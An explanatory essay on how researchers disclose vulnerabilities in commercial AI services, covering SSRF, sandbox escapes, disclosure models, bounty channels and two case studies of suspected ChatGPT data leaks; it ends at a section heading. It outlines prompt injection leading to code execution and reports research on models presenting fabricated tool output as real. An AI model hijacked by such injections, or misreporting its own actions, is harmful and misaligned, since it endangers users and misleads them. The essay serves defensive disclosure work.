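# Disclosing security vulnerabilities in commercial AI services while withholding the most severe findings

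## Vulnerabilities in AI services and the ways of disclosing them

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other commercial AI services are web applications built around a large language model. Like other web applications, they have vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone break a system's security, for example by reading data or running code without permission. The companies that run the services (the vendors) find some of these vulnerabilities themselves. Independent security researchers find others, and then have to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before making them public.

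Researchers who find several flaws in one service often publish the milder ones, such as ways of getting the model to misbehave, and withhold the most dangerous until the vendor has fixed them. The withheld flaws are typically server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets an outsider make the vendor's server send requests of their choosing, or remote code execution (RCE), which lets an outsider run their own program on the vendor's machine. Both occur in the software around the model and can give an attacker access to the infrastructure that serves all of the vendor's customers.

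### The parts of an AI service

Several layers of software handle a question typed into a chatbot. The model is a very large set of numbers used to turn text into more text. It cannot open a web page or delete a file by itself. A web application around the model manages accounts, payments, stored conversations and uploaded files. The application also gives the model tools, which are ordinary programs that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. These tools can, for example, fetch a web page, search a mailbox or run code. The software runs on cloud machines, often rented from a company such as Microsoft or Amazon. These machines hold the keys to databases, file stores and each other.

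The tools have become much more powerful in a short time. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Simon Willison (2026) found that in January of that year ChatGPT could run commands in Bash, the usual command language of Linux machines, run programs in ten languages besides Python, and download a file from the web and work on it, even in a free account. Claude has had a comparable feature since September 2025. In *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*, Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's announcement ended with a warning that the feature's internet access might put users' data at risk.

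### Model-behaviour flaws and software flaws

A model-behaviour flaw is a fault in the model's output or actions. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it follows them as if the user had given them. A software flaw is a fault in the code around the model, such as a missing check on an address or an overly broad permission.

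Engineers can usually find the line or setting behind a software flaw, correct it and test that the correction holds. A jailbreak has no such line. The vendor can retrain the model or add a filter, and a different wording may then get through. In an earlier version of the rules for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, OpenAI gave this as its reason for turning model safety issues away: they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". (Since March 2026 a separate programme, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, has taken some of them.)

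MITRE, an American non-profit, makes a similar distinction in its public list of types of software weakness. It now sorts the weaknesses found in AI products into two groups. One covers weaknesses specific to AI technology, such as model settings that produce too many wrong outputs. The other, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, covers faults that are just as common in products without AI, including SSRF.

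Definitions of a vulnerability vary in breadth. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and add a looser clause about conditions that allow a breach of security policy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form, prefer the broader term "flaw", which they use for breaches of any explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. A chatbot that can be prompted to abuse its users has a flaw in this sense, though few security engineers would call that a vulnerability.

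*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes two opposing views on whether AI vulnerabilities should be treated differently from conventional ones. One view is that vendors need special policies for AI vulnerabilities because they exploit rules that a system has inferred from data, rather than rules written by people. The other is that only the outcome counts, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it worked on a database or a language model.

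The outcome view seems right about severity, but the mechanism matters a good deal for disclosure, because keeping a finding secret until it is fixed makes sense only when a fix is likely. A vendor can add a missing address check the same day, but a susceptibility to prompt injection may last as long as the model does. It may also affect other vendors, since Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many AI systems at once.

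The two kinds of vulnerability can also combine. MITRE's *CWE-918*, the list's entry on SSRF, includes a case in which a framework for connecting language models to other software was open to prompt injection. The injection forced the service to retrieve data from any address the attacker chose, which amounted to SSRF. In a case like this, a researcher who published the injection as harmless but withheld the SSRF would still have revealed part of the attack.

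### Server-side request forgery

Many websites fetch content from an address that a user supplies. For example, a user pastes the address of a picture and the site downloads it. *Server Side Request Forgery*, a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin, lists file uploads and checking web pages as typical reasons for fetching content this way. The user controls only the address, and the server connects to it, reads the response and often shows it to the user.

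MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* explains that a server usually has broader access than an outside visitor. A company's firewall blocks strangers from its internal machines but lets its own servers through. So if the site does not check where an address leads, an outsider can supply one that points to an internal machine. That machine answers because the request comes from a server it trusts, and the server fetches a page that the outsider could not have reached directly.

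A machine on a cloud platform needs credentials to prove its identity to the storage and databases it uses. On the large platforms, it gets them from a small internal service that only that machine can reach. This service is an especially valuable target for server-side request forgery (SSRF), because an SSRF flaw may let an outsider make the machine request credentials and pass them on, usually as a temporary access token. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* covers a 2025 case of this kind, which OpenAI has since fixed. The harm depends on what the token gives access to, which may be almost nothing or may be storage containing other customers' files. The finder often cannot tell which without going further than they should.

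MITRE lists three consequences of SSRF: reading data, bypassing access controls and, in some cases, running unauthorised code. It also marks the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI technology, a label it does not give to web servers in general. The defences it recommends suggest that this is because assistants that browse the web are harder to protect. If a product needs to contact only a few known places, its makers can list those places and block all others. An assistant that must be able to read any web page cannot use such a list, so its makers have to list the forbidden destinations instead. MITRE rates this approach as moderately effective and notes that attackers can often get around it, but says it may still be the strongest option available.

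Vendors can also limit which web addresses a service will fetch. When Willison had ChatGPT assemble an address and then asked it to download from there, the tool refused because the address had not already appeared in the conversation. This restriction mainly guards against attackers tricking a model into sending out private data inside a web address, but it also narrows what an outsider can make the service fetch. Willison thought it was safe but wondered how it would hold up against an experienced attacker.

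### Remote code execution and the sandbox

SSRF only lets an outsider send requests, whereas RCE lets them run their own program on the vendor's machine with the permissions of the hijacked software. The program can read files and keys stored there, alter data, and perhaps remain after the vendor fixes the original flaw. On an ordinary website, RCE is among the most severe flaws, and any sign that a visitor's code has run on the server is cause for alarm.

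AI services complicate this because many of them run users' code on purpose. For example, a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, and the model writes a short program that the service runs to draw it. To do this safely, the vendor runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and little or no network access. The vendor can let code do almost anything inside the sandbox because it should contain nothing worth stealing.

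Newcomers often misjudge where the security boundary is. The forum post *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter* described ways around the apparent limits of ChatGPT's code feature. A commenter who had helped to build the feature replied that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was meant as a security boundary. The commenter called the feature "a code execution service" in which users were supposed to be able to look around and run code. The model's own account of what it could do was not a reliable guide to its real limits. In its earlier bounty rules, OpenAI also called code execution inside the sandbox an intended feature and asked anyone who thought they had got outside to supply evidence.

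The flaw, then, is an escape, in which code gets from the sandbox to the machine hosting it, to another customer's sandbox or to the vendor's internal network. Each useful feature makes escapes harder to prevent. The environment that Willison examined could not make network requests of its own, but it could install software packages from the internet through an intermediary server that OpenAI had set up to fetch them. This design is sensible, but it adds another component that has to be free of mistakes.

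### Who is involved

The finder of a vulnerability may want it fixed, and may also want credit, money or a conference talk. Most of these depend on eventually being allowed to discuss the finding in public. The vendor wants time to repair the flaw and generally wants to avoid bad publicity. Users want to know whether anyone has read their data and whether they should do anything about it. Attackers want the technical details while the flaw is still open, and they also read public blog posts about vulnerabilities.

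Sometimes a coordinator mediates between the finder of a vulnerability and the vendor. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for decades, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does it too. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, its staff collect reports, check them against earlier ones for duplicates, and then analyse the technical issue and its risks with the vendor. Because a coordinator has no stake in the product or the discovery, it can help when the finder and vendor no longer trust each other.

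Vendors cannot decide by themselves when a vulnerability in their products becomes public. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that vendors are not the only ones who can find flaws in their products. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order to US government agencies, reminds them that anyone who holds information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time, with or without notice. Contracts and laws may deter the finder from publishing but cannot prevent it, so a vendor that wants a few weeks of silence has to give people a reason to agree.

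### Ways of disclosing a vulnerability

Under non-disclosure, the finder, the vendor or both keep everything private, sometimes under a signed agreement. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes the hope that attackers will not learn of a flaw that nobody mentions. Vendors may also wish to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. In one variant, the vendor tells only its customers, which is hard to keep up for a product with millions of them. It is hard to tell whether secrecy works because, as CERT/CC notes, the cases are hidden by definition. Its weakness is that the finder's silence does not stop someone else from discovering the same flaw independently.

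In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an announced deadline. The argument for it is that the vendor gets time to fix the flaw before attackers hear of it, and the public still finds out eventually. The deadline is meant to stop vendors from delaying indefinitely. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, as it stood in June 2026, Google's team of vulnerability researchers would publish at the deadline even if the vendor had no patch. The main worry about coordination is that the waiting period, known as an embargo, grows longer. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that an embargo with many participants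 is more likely to leak.

Partial disclosure means publishing some of the facts and withholding the rest. CERT/CC describes the usual purpose as slowing attackers down until a fix is ready, while giving users enough information to protect themselves. For example, the finder might name the product and the type of flaw but leave out the proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw. A finder with several findings can also publish some in full and say only that the others exist. Readers then have to take more on trust, because they can't check the withheld findings. Partial disclosure also carries a risk, since a hint about where a flaw lies can save a capable attacker a lot of searching.

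Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a vulnerability, typically with a proof of concept. In some cases the vendor learns of the flaw only when the public does. According to CERT/CC's summary, supporters believe that customers deserve to know the full extent of a product's problems so that they can defend themselves, press the vendor to act and choose better next time. Full disclosure also lets other researchers reproduce the finding, which a vaguer account may not allow. Critics object that attackers get a working method on the day of publication, before the vendor has started on a repair.

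A finder can combine coordinated disclosure, which sets the order in which people learn of a flaw, with partial disclosure, which limits how much they learn. For example, the finder might report everything to the vendor immediately, publish an outline a week later, and release the details after the fix. Finders who withhold severe findings from the public usually do it this way, and it becomes non-disclosure only if they never publish the details.

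Many people still call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", but some researchers object that the name prejudges the finder's conduct. It implies that a finder who goes public without waiting for the vendor is irresponsible, even if the vendor has sat on the report for a year while users were at risk. "Coordinated" describes what the parties do without judging them. People who keep the older word can answer that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers third parties, and that a finder ought to feel some responsibility for that. The argument is old (CERT/CC borrows some of its terms from a 2003 paper titled "How Do We Define Responsible Disclosure?"), and usage has not settled. The joint guidance of July 2026 has "coordinated" in its title, but the US National Security Agency's press release announcing it referred to ensuring "responsible disclosure".

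### Hosted services and installed software

Most thinking about disclosure developed around software that people install on their own machines. The vendor issues a patch, but each user has to apply it, and many are slow to do so. Patient attackers can find the flaw by comparing the new version with the old one. But users can also examine and test their copy, and switch off the faulty part while they wait for a patch.

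A hosted AI service runs on the vendor's machines, so a fix there protects every user. When OpenAI corrects a flaw on ChatGPT's servers, for example, no outdated copies remain on users' computers, and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. But users cannot apply a fix themselves, inspect the code, or tell whether somebody has already exploited the flaw, because only the vendor has the logs.

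A vendor can fix a serious vulnerability without telling anyone. CERT/CC calls this a silent fix and objects that users are far less likely to install a fix that nobody has described to them. That objection does not apply to a hosted service, where users have nothing to install. But customers still never find out that their data was exposed, competitors with the same design do not think to check it, and there is no public record of the researcher's work.

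For years, cloud companies customarily said nothing about vulnerabilities that required no customer action, reasoning that customers did not need to know about them. Security researchers had long complained about this silence, according to The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities*. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) cites a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE identifier for a cloud vulnerability only if the flaw "requires customer or peer action to resolve". In June 2024, Microsoft promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVE records for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act, with a tag to show that the flaw affected only a hosted service. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, holds a copy of one such record, *CVE-2026-41105* (2026), for an SSRF flaw.

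The general rules have moved in the same direction. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, organisations that issue identifiers should disclose a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, and must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that the technology is cloud or AI. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners covers online services and advises vendors against silent fixes and blanket secrecy agreements. None of this compels an AI company to disclose a vulnerability, because "should" in the CVE rules means recommended, the rules bind only organisations that have joined the programme, and the guidance is advisory.

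Withholding the details of an unfixed flaw harms users less in a hosted service than in installed software, because most of them could do little with the details beyond disconnecting a mailbox or deleting some old conversations. Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, however, the finder's account may be the only one the public ever gets. Microsoft fixed a group of flaws in its Azure Machine Learning service on 9 May 2024, after reports from outside security firms including Wiz. It did publish a summary, under a title about SSRF, but not until 17 June, more than five weeks after the fix (Microsoft, 2024).

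Hosted and installed software can also overlap, because AI services often contain open-source components that thousands of other organisations run on their own machines. MITRE's entry on SSRF includes the example of a toolkit for language models that would fetch images from any address, and that attackers exploited in April 2026 to probe for other machines. If a flaw found in a chatbot is in such a component, the chatbot's vendor can fix its own service in an hour, but everyone else who runs the component is still exposed.

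## Confirming that a finding is real without harming users

A finder who suspects a serious flaw in an AI service should confirm it before reporting it, but vendors forbid many of the tests that would do so. Copying a customer database off the vendor's machine would prove remote code execution (RCE), but it would also be an attack that harms those customers. Language models make confirmation harder because they can generate text that looks exactly like the result of a successful attack when no attack has worked.

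### Limits on testing

Vendors set broadly similar limits. OpenAI's earlier bounty rules required researchers to use only their own accounts. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they had to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy forbids researchers to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to show that it exists. They may not keep any data they come across and must mention accidental access in their report.

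In practice, this means stopping once the flaw is confirmed. Suppose a finder gets the vendor's server to request a page from an internal machine, which is enough to show server-side request forgery (SSRF). Collecting an access token and using it to list files would show how severe the flaw is, but it would also be an intrusion, and the vendor can determine the severity by looking up the token's permissions.

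A finder can test whether one customer can see another's data by opening two accounts, storing a long random phrase in one, and looking for it from the other. If the phrase turns up, the leak is real, because a model would not generate the same phrase by chance. The test exposes only the finder's own data, but it works only for leaks that the finder can trigger on purpose.

Finders are most tempted to go further when a service displays what look like passwords or keys. Trying a key is the quickest way to learn whether it is genuine, but a genuine key would give the finder unauthorized access to a system. *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination* describes a more careful approach. This 2026 case study examines AI Fiesta, a service that shows answers from several models side by side. The study's author stayed inside one paid account, tried none of the keys and connected to none of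 the machines named in the output.

### What to record and report

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists what a report should contain, including the type and location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and supporting material such as logs or screenshots. For an AI service, a finder should also note the exact time, the product, the model version, and whether they used the website, the phone app, or the API (the interface through which other programs use the service).

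The access route matters because a model can behave differently depending on the software around it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), one model called its tools in 61% of runs in one test set-up and 93.5% in another. The time of a request matters because the vendor may have to find it among millions. Anthropic makes that search easier by requiring bounty researchers to register with a recognisable email address and add their username to every request.

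Good records also make up for evidence that the finder has to delete. Someone who has seen and deleted a stranger's medical file can still tell the vendor what kind of document it was and when and in which conversation it appeared, so the vendor can look up the rest.

A report should separate what the finder observed from what they inferred. "The reply contained a medical record that I had not uploaded" is an observation. Saying the record belongs to another customer is an inference, and attributing it to a storage error is a further guess. The AI Fiesta study makes this separation by reporting high confidence that realistic keys appeared on the screen, but low confidence in the models' explanations of where they came from.

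Finders who use automated tools should check the results themselves before reporting them. Google's *Verify the output of the tools* warns that scanner results can almost never be taken at face value. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close false or purely theoretical reports generated by scanners or written by AI.

### Output that a model has invented

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If the text so far looks like a server log, the model will likely continue it with times, addresses and file names, whether or not any server exists. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude such invented content, called hallucinations, from their security bounties. OpenAI's earlier rules mentioned made-up secrets and models that imitate a computer running code.

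Chatbots sometimes invent command results in ordinary use. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations and found several in which a chatbot presented made-up output as the result of running code, and others in which it falsely claimed to have opened a link. Some users objected, while others carried on as if nothing were wrong.

The software around the model can cause this. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested 13 models and found that, in runs that ended in a wrong answer, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from zero to 42.5%. In nearly all the failed runs where a proprietary model had used no tool, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the user received the result the model had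 predicted.

Invention is also common when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, for values such as account balances, using a tool that always failed. When the tool reported an error, the model told the user. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of the replies were misleading, mostly because they gave an invented or unusable value as the answer. This can mislead anyone probing a vendor's internal systems. If a security filter blocks a request by returning an empty page instead of an error, the model may invent the page's contents.

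Asking the model where its output came from does not help confirm that a finding is real. The AI Fiesta study asked several models to search for files with generic names that a finder might guess. The output included database records, keys and a message reporting a successful search. One model labelled several keys as real and named the files that supposedly held them, while another labelled the same kinds of values as synthetic. The claim that the files were real was also later retracted. Accurate details of the author's career, which the service had stored, appeared among the invented material and made it more convincing.

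A model can also generate text that looks like another user's conversation without access to one. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models minimal prompts, sometimes only a word such as "Actually" or a punctuation mark. Most of the 256,000 resulting texts were coherent, and they covered subjects from law and cooking to competitive programming. Some of the output from Llama, Meta's family of models, contained working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Even a real personal detail therefore does not prove that data leaked from another user's session, because the model may have learned it in training.

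Most people never see this behaviour. When Kwon and Zou put the same openings into the usual chat format, the models tended to ask what the user wanted. So someone who gets a fluent answer to a question they never asked may reasonably suspect it was meant for someone else.

### Evidence for SSRF and code execution

For software flaws, the useful evidence comes from outside the model's text. To test for SSRF, a finder can set up a new web address on a server they own, tell nobody else about it and have the AI service fetch it. A request in the server's log shows that something connected. The finder must then check that the connection came from the vendor's server, because it may have come from the finder's own browser, as Jorian Woltjer points out in notes on SSRF.

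This log entry is much better evidence than a chatbot's statement that it has read the page, but it does not prove a vulnerability, because browsing assistants are meant to fetch public pages. In *IP/Port scanning via Google services*, Google explains that it does not consider requests to public addresses a vulnerability in themselves, but wants reports from anyone who can use them to explore its internal networks. The finder still has to show that the service will connect to systems that should be off limits.

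According to Meta's bounty guidelines on SSRF, the company runs a harmless page inside its own network that researchers can target. Any request that reaches the page alerts Meta's security team. The page also contains a token. Researchers who quote it show that they could read the response as well as send the request. Meta pays up to $40,000 for SSRF with the token and up to $30,000 without it. SecurityWeek reported that when the company, then called Facebook, introduced such a tool in 2021, it explained that outsiders cannot directly observe a server's vulnerable behaviour.

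Neither Anthropic's 2026 policy nor OpenAI's earlier rules mention a test page of this kind. Without one, a finder may have to choose between submitting weak evidence and accessing an internal machine without permission. AI vendors could easily copy Meta's idea, and it would prevent many disputes between vendors and finders.

For code execution, the finder has to show that a program ran, and then that it ran somewhere it should not have. To test whether a program ran, a long calculation on random input is better than a simple sum, which a model can often get right without running one. The finder can check the answer by repeating the calculation on their own computer.

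Even then, the program may have run inside the sandbox, as intended. As evidence of an escape, OpenAI required the output of a standard command that prints details of the operating system. It published the sandbox's own output for that command so that finders could recognise it. But a model can invent system details, so this check is useful only after the finder has shown that commands are really running.

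### Why repeating the prompt may settle nothing

Engineers normally confirm a bug by reproducing it, which works reasonably well for flaws in model behaviour. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a method of hijacking an AI agent only if it succeeds at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. For a suspected leak of user data, repeating the test can suggest a leak that isn't real or miss one that is.

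A fault can recur reliably without leaking anything. In *GPT-5 "Retry" Behavior and Cross-Session Context Contamination*, Aharon described a fault that the security company Knostic had reproduced in several ChatGPT accounts. When a user retried a failed message, the reply was about something unrelated. Aharon suspected that the service was mixing up conversations, but had not confirmed that any user's data was exposed. The retry request contained no message, so the model could also have produced the unrelated reply by writing from an empty input. Reproducing the fault showed that there was a bug, but not which explanation was correct.

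A real leak, on the other hand, may never recur for the person who saw it. AI services process many customers' requests on the same machines and cache intermediate results to save work. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes how one customer's data can reach another if the cache does not properly separate customers. A bug in ChatGPT's serving system caused a major leak between users in 2023, according to *Here is a GIFT* (2026).

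Whether a fault appears may depend on what other customers are doing at the time. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes prompts that gave stable answers alone or alongside an ordinary request, but corrupted answers alongside a particular kind of request. An outsider repeating a prompt on a public service can't control who else is using the service.

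Whether a model's reply reveals a breach also depends partly on chance. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers tested whether one client of a model server could load another client's saved conversation. It could in all 200 trials, but the other client's secret appeared in only 126 of the model's replies. Someone reading the other 74 would have seen no sign of the breach.

The vendor can use its own logs to settle whether a finding is real. The logs can show what input the model received, which stored data the service retrieved and whether the suspicious text matches another customer's records. Outsiders can't see these logs, so the finder depends on somebody at the vendor to check them. Two reports to OpenAI show how important that check can be.

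### The requilence report

On 29 May 2025, a researcher using the name requilence (2025) was transcribing long audio recordings with one of OpenAI's models. The model sometimes returned text unrelated to the recording. These passages were in various languages and read like replies to other people's questions. One was a detailed financial report on a company in Kazakhstan, with ratios and Cyrillic headings.

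To test whether the model could have made this up, requilence asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search turned off. ChatGPT replied that it had no financial statements for the company. This reply did not prove, as requilence believed, that the original report came from another user's session in which web search was on. One model's refusal to supply figures on request shows very little about whether another model will invent them unprompted.

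requilence emailed OpenAI the same day, avoiding the bounty platform because of its confidentiality terms, and received only an automated acknowledgement. A second email on 10 June brought no human reply either. On 15 July, requilence published a warning that an unpatched flaw let people see ChatGPT responses intended for other users, and advised readers not to share sensitive content with OpenAI's models. The warning gave no technical details and did not mention audio.

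One reader asked whether the cause might be an empty input, which was already known to make OpenAI's models produce random text. requilence ruled this out, but nobody else knew enough to test that explanation.

OpenAI's security team replied the next morning with essentially that explanation. If a recording produced too many tokens (the units into which a model divides its input), the service discarded the entire input, and the model generated text starting from a random token. According to requilence, OpenAI also confirmed that a fix was already in place.

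requilence accepted this, apologised and went back to the Kazakh report. Most of its figures were suspiciously round, and they did not match public filings or press reports. Checking them in May would have cast doubt on the leak before anyone published a warning. A deliberately empty recording would have been another safe test.

### The Uzonyi report

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, had the opposite experience. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a case study published on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, describes how ChatGPT showed him what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. He reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for more information and proof of impact.

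Uzonyi filed a second report insisting that the data was real. Reviewers treated it as a duplicate, so he filed a third and marked it urgent. The closed report was eventually reopened. He was told that a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying issue, though it "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, gave the report its top priority rating, P1, and paid him $2,000.

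The published case study contradicts itself about what OpenAI confirmed. In the abstract, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the output was another user's authentic session and file data, including health information. But according to a statement further down, OpenAI did not confirm that the content was another user's authentic information, or that it contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that the output "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to the conversation. Uzonyi believes that OpenAI checked the text against real records, but he describes this as an unconfirmed inference.

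The rating and payment are good evidence that the fault was real and that OpenAI took it seriously. They do not show that the medical record was real, since requilence's invented text also came from a genuine bug. OpenAI told requilence that the model had invented all of the text, but told Uzonyi only that it had not confirmed his reading. A company has reason to be cautious about confirming such a reading because, as Uzonyi notes, exposing health data can create a legal duty to notify people. The public evidence does not establish where Uzonyi's text came from.

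Uzonyi argues that when a report contains specific and consistent personal data, the vendor should check its logs before closing the report. He thinks a model would be unlikely to invent such data. The Kazakh financial report is a strong counterexample, but his recommendation does not depend on that claim. Someone with access to the logs could have found requilence's empty input in May and investigated Uzonyi's medical record when he first reported it.

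The wording of his reports may also have worked against him. The third had "prompt injection" in its title, although Uzonyi now says no injection was involved and blames a confusion of terms. A reviewer could easily have thought the report described a flaw in the model's behaviour. Plainly describing what appeared on the screen, without naming a cause, would have avoided the problem.

### Mistakes in a warning without details

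requilence withheld the technical details to protect users, which would have been sensible if the leak had been real. But it also stopped readers from finding the mistake. Had they known about the long recordings, they could have compared the results with those from an empty input, probably within hours. Uzonyi's case study has the same limitation. He withholds the prompts and the medical details for good reasons, and as a result outsiders cannot judge between his reading and OpenAI's.

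Claiming less is a better remedy than publishing everything, because if the leak is real, full publication would show every reader how to see strangers' conversations. requilence could have written that an OpenAI product was returning text unrelated to the user's input, and that the source of the text was unclear. That would have been true both on 15 July and after OpenAI's reply.

Corrections also spread less widely than warnings. requilence's page still shows the original claims, including the supposed proof, above the update that withdraws them. A summary on the news aggregator FeedBagel, labeled "extra trustworthy", repeats that the flaw exposes other users' responses and remains unpatched, but omits the correction.

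OpenAI corrected the public error after only a day, but it could have stood for much longer if the company had stayed silent. Readers who distrusted OpenAI also had little reason to accept its word over the finder's. The correction became credible because requilence then published the missing details, including the audio limit and the passage about the Kazakh company, so others could examine them.

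## Choosing where to report

Large AI vendors run separate channels for reporting different kinds of flaw. A reviewer on one channel may close a report that a reviewer on another would have accepted.

### Matching a flaw to a channel

Where to report a flaw depends mainly on what has to change to fix it. Fixing server-side request forgery (SSRF) or remote code execution (RCE) requires a change to code or permissions, so these flaws belong in the vendor's security bounty. A few vendors also run a safety bounty for product abuse that doesn't require a break-in, such as a prompt injection that makes someone's AI agent reveal private data. Jailbreaks usually fit neither bounty. Vendors that want jailbreak reports tend to accept them at a model-safety email address or through a programme that researchers must apply to join.

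The company whose name is on the product may be unable to fix the flaw. Many AI products are applications built on another company's model, and the flaw may be in the application, the model or open-source software that either one uses. Some companies publish no way to report flaws, and an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC may then be the only option.

Reporting to the wrong channel is usually fixable. OpenAI (2026) moves misdirected reports between its security and safety bounties, and Google advises anyone who is unsure to use its main reward programme. But delay can lose a researcher the bounty at Anthropic, which pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw. Competition to be first has grown. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which it attributes to researchers working with AI.

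### A prompt injection that leads to code execution

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads customers' incoming email and can run short programs to analyse the attachments. The company rents its language model from another firm. A researcher finds that instructions hidden in an email can make the model write whatever program the sender wants. Because a setting is wrong, the program runs outside the sandbox, on a machine that serves all the company's customers.

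This finding combines a flaw in the model's behaviour, the prompt injection, with a software flaw, the escape from the sandbox. A reviewer who sees the title "Jailbreak of the email assistant" will probably expect a report about a chatbot swearing, and may close it as out of scope. If the title is "Anyone who can email a customer can run code on your server", a reviewer can see that the finding is serious, whatever their views on AI.

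The second title works better because vendors tend to base their rules on a flaw's effect. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injection that harms only the attacker. It pays up to $30,000 for code injection and at most $8,000 for manipulating the model's responses, and a report that fits several categories earns the highest single award. Even a vendor with no AI rules may respond when the effect is clear. Piao and colleagues found that the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI vulnerabilities. But Cursor had patched one that its own notice described as arbitrary code execution through prompt injection.

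Microsoft also excludes cases in which the model only pretends to run code, so the report needs outside evidence that the code ran. The report should describe the injection too, even if the title doesn't, because an assistant with a repaired sandbox might still follow hidden instructions to forward someone's mail.

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, unless a researcher has to chain several together to show their impact. By that rule, the injection and the sandbox escape belong in a single report if the escape depends on the injection. The researcher should first check whether an ordinary customer can escape the sandbox just by asking the assistant to run a program. If so, the escape is a vulnerability by itself, and the injection only lets more people exploit it. Reporting the escape separately would then keep a dispute about the injection from delaying the fix.

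The report should go to the company that sells the assistant, because that company controls the sandbox. The model's maker could train the model to be less likely to follow instructions in emails, but it cannot change a setting on the seller's server. The researcher can tell the model's maker about the prompt injection in general terms without mentioning the sandbox escape.

### What AI vendors accept

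Piao and colleagues tried to measure how AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They narrowed lists of products in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market-research firm, to 264 companies, then looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. About 40% of the companies paid bounties, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

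Companies that make models were much more likely than the rest to have a reporting channel. Only 8% lacked one, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who finds a flaw in a leading chatbot is therefore more likely to have a way to report it than someone who finds one in a less familiar product.

The researchers then collected all 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities in the 48 policies and counted how often vendors accepted or excluded each type. Vendors accepted flaws defined by their effect on the system, such as access to another customer's data, in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7.

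Vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that outsiders' results could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch such flaws. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to ignore a jailbreak that produces a rude poem, but not one that produces instructions for making a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

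A finder with a borderline case can answer these objections in advance by stating in the report who is harmed besides the person typing, giving the number of attempts and successes, and proposing a specific change that would stop the attack.

The scope figures rest on only 48 policies, so the acceptance rate would look quite different if two vendors changed their position on jailbreaks. The figures also describe written policies, and reviewers may treat actual reports differently. The 216 companies that did not mention AI include some, like Cursor, that accept AI flaws under their general rules, and the researchers could not see inside private programmes. They also did not test whether rewording a report gets it accepted. Still, the gap between 29 of 32 and 3 of 11 is wide enough to make the advice about titles reasonable.

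Their record of policy changes stops in August 2025, when they classed OpenAI among the vendors that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid reporting channel. That classification is no longer accurate.

### Current programmes at four large vendors

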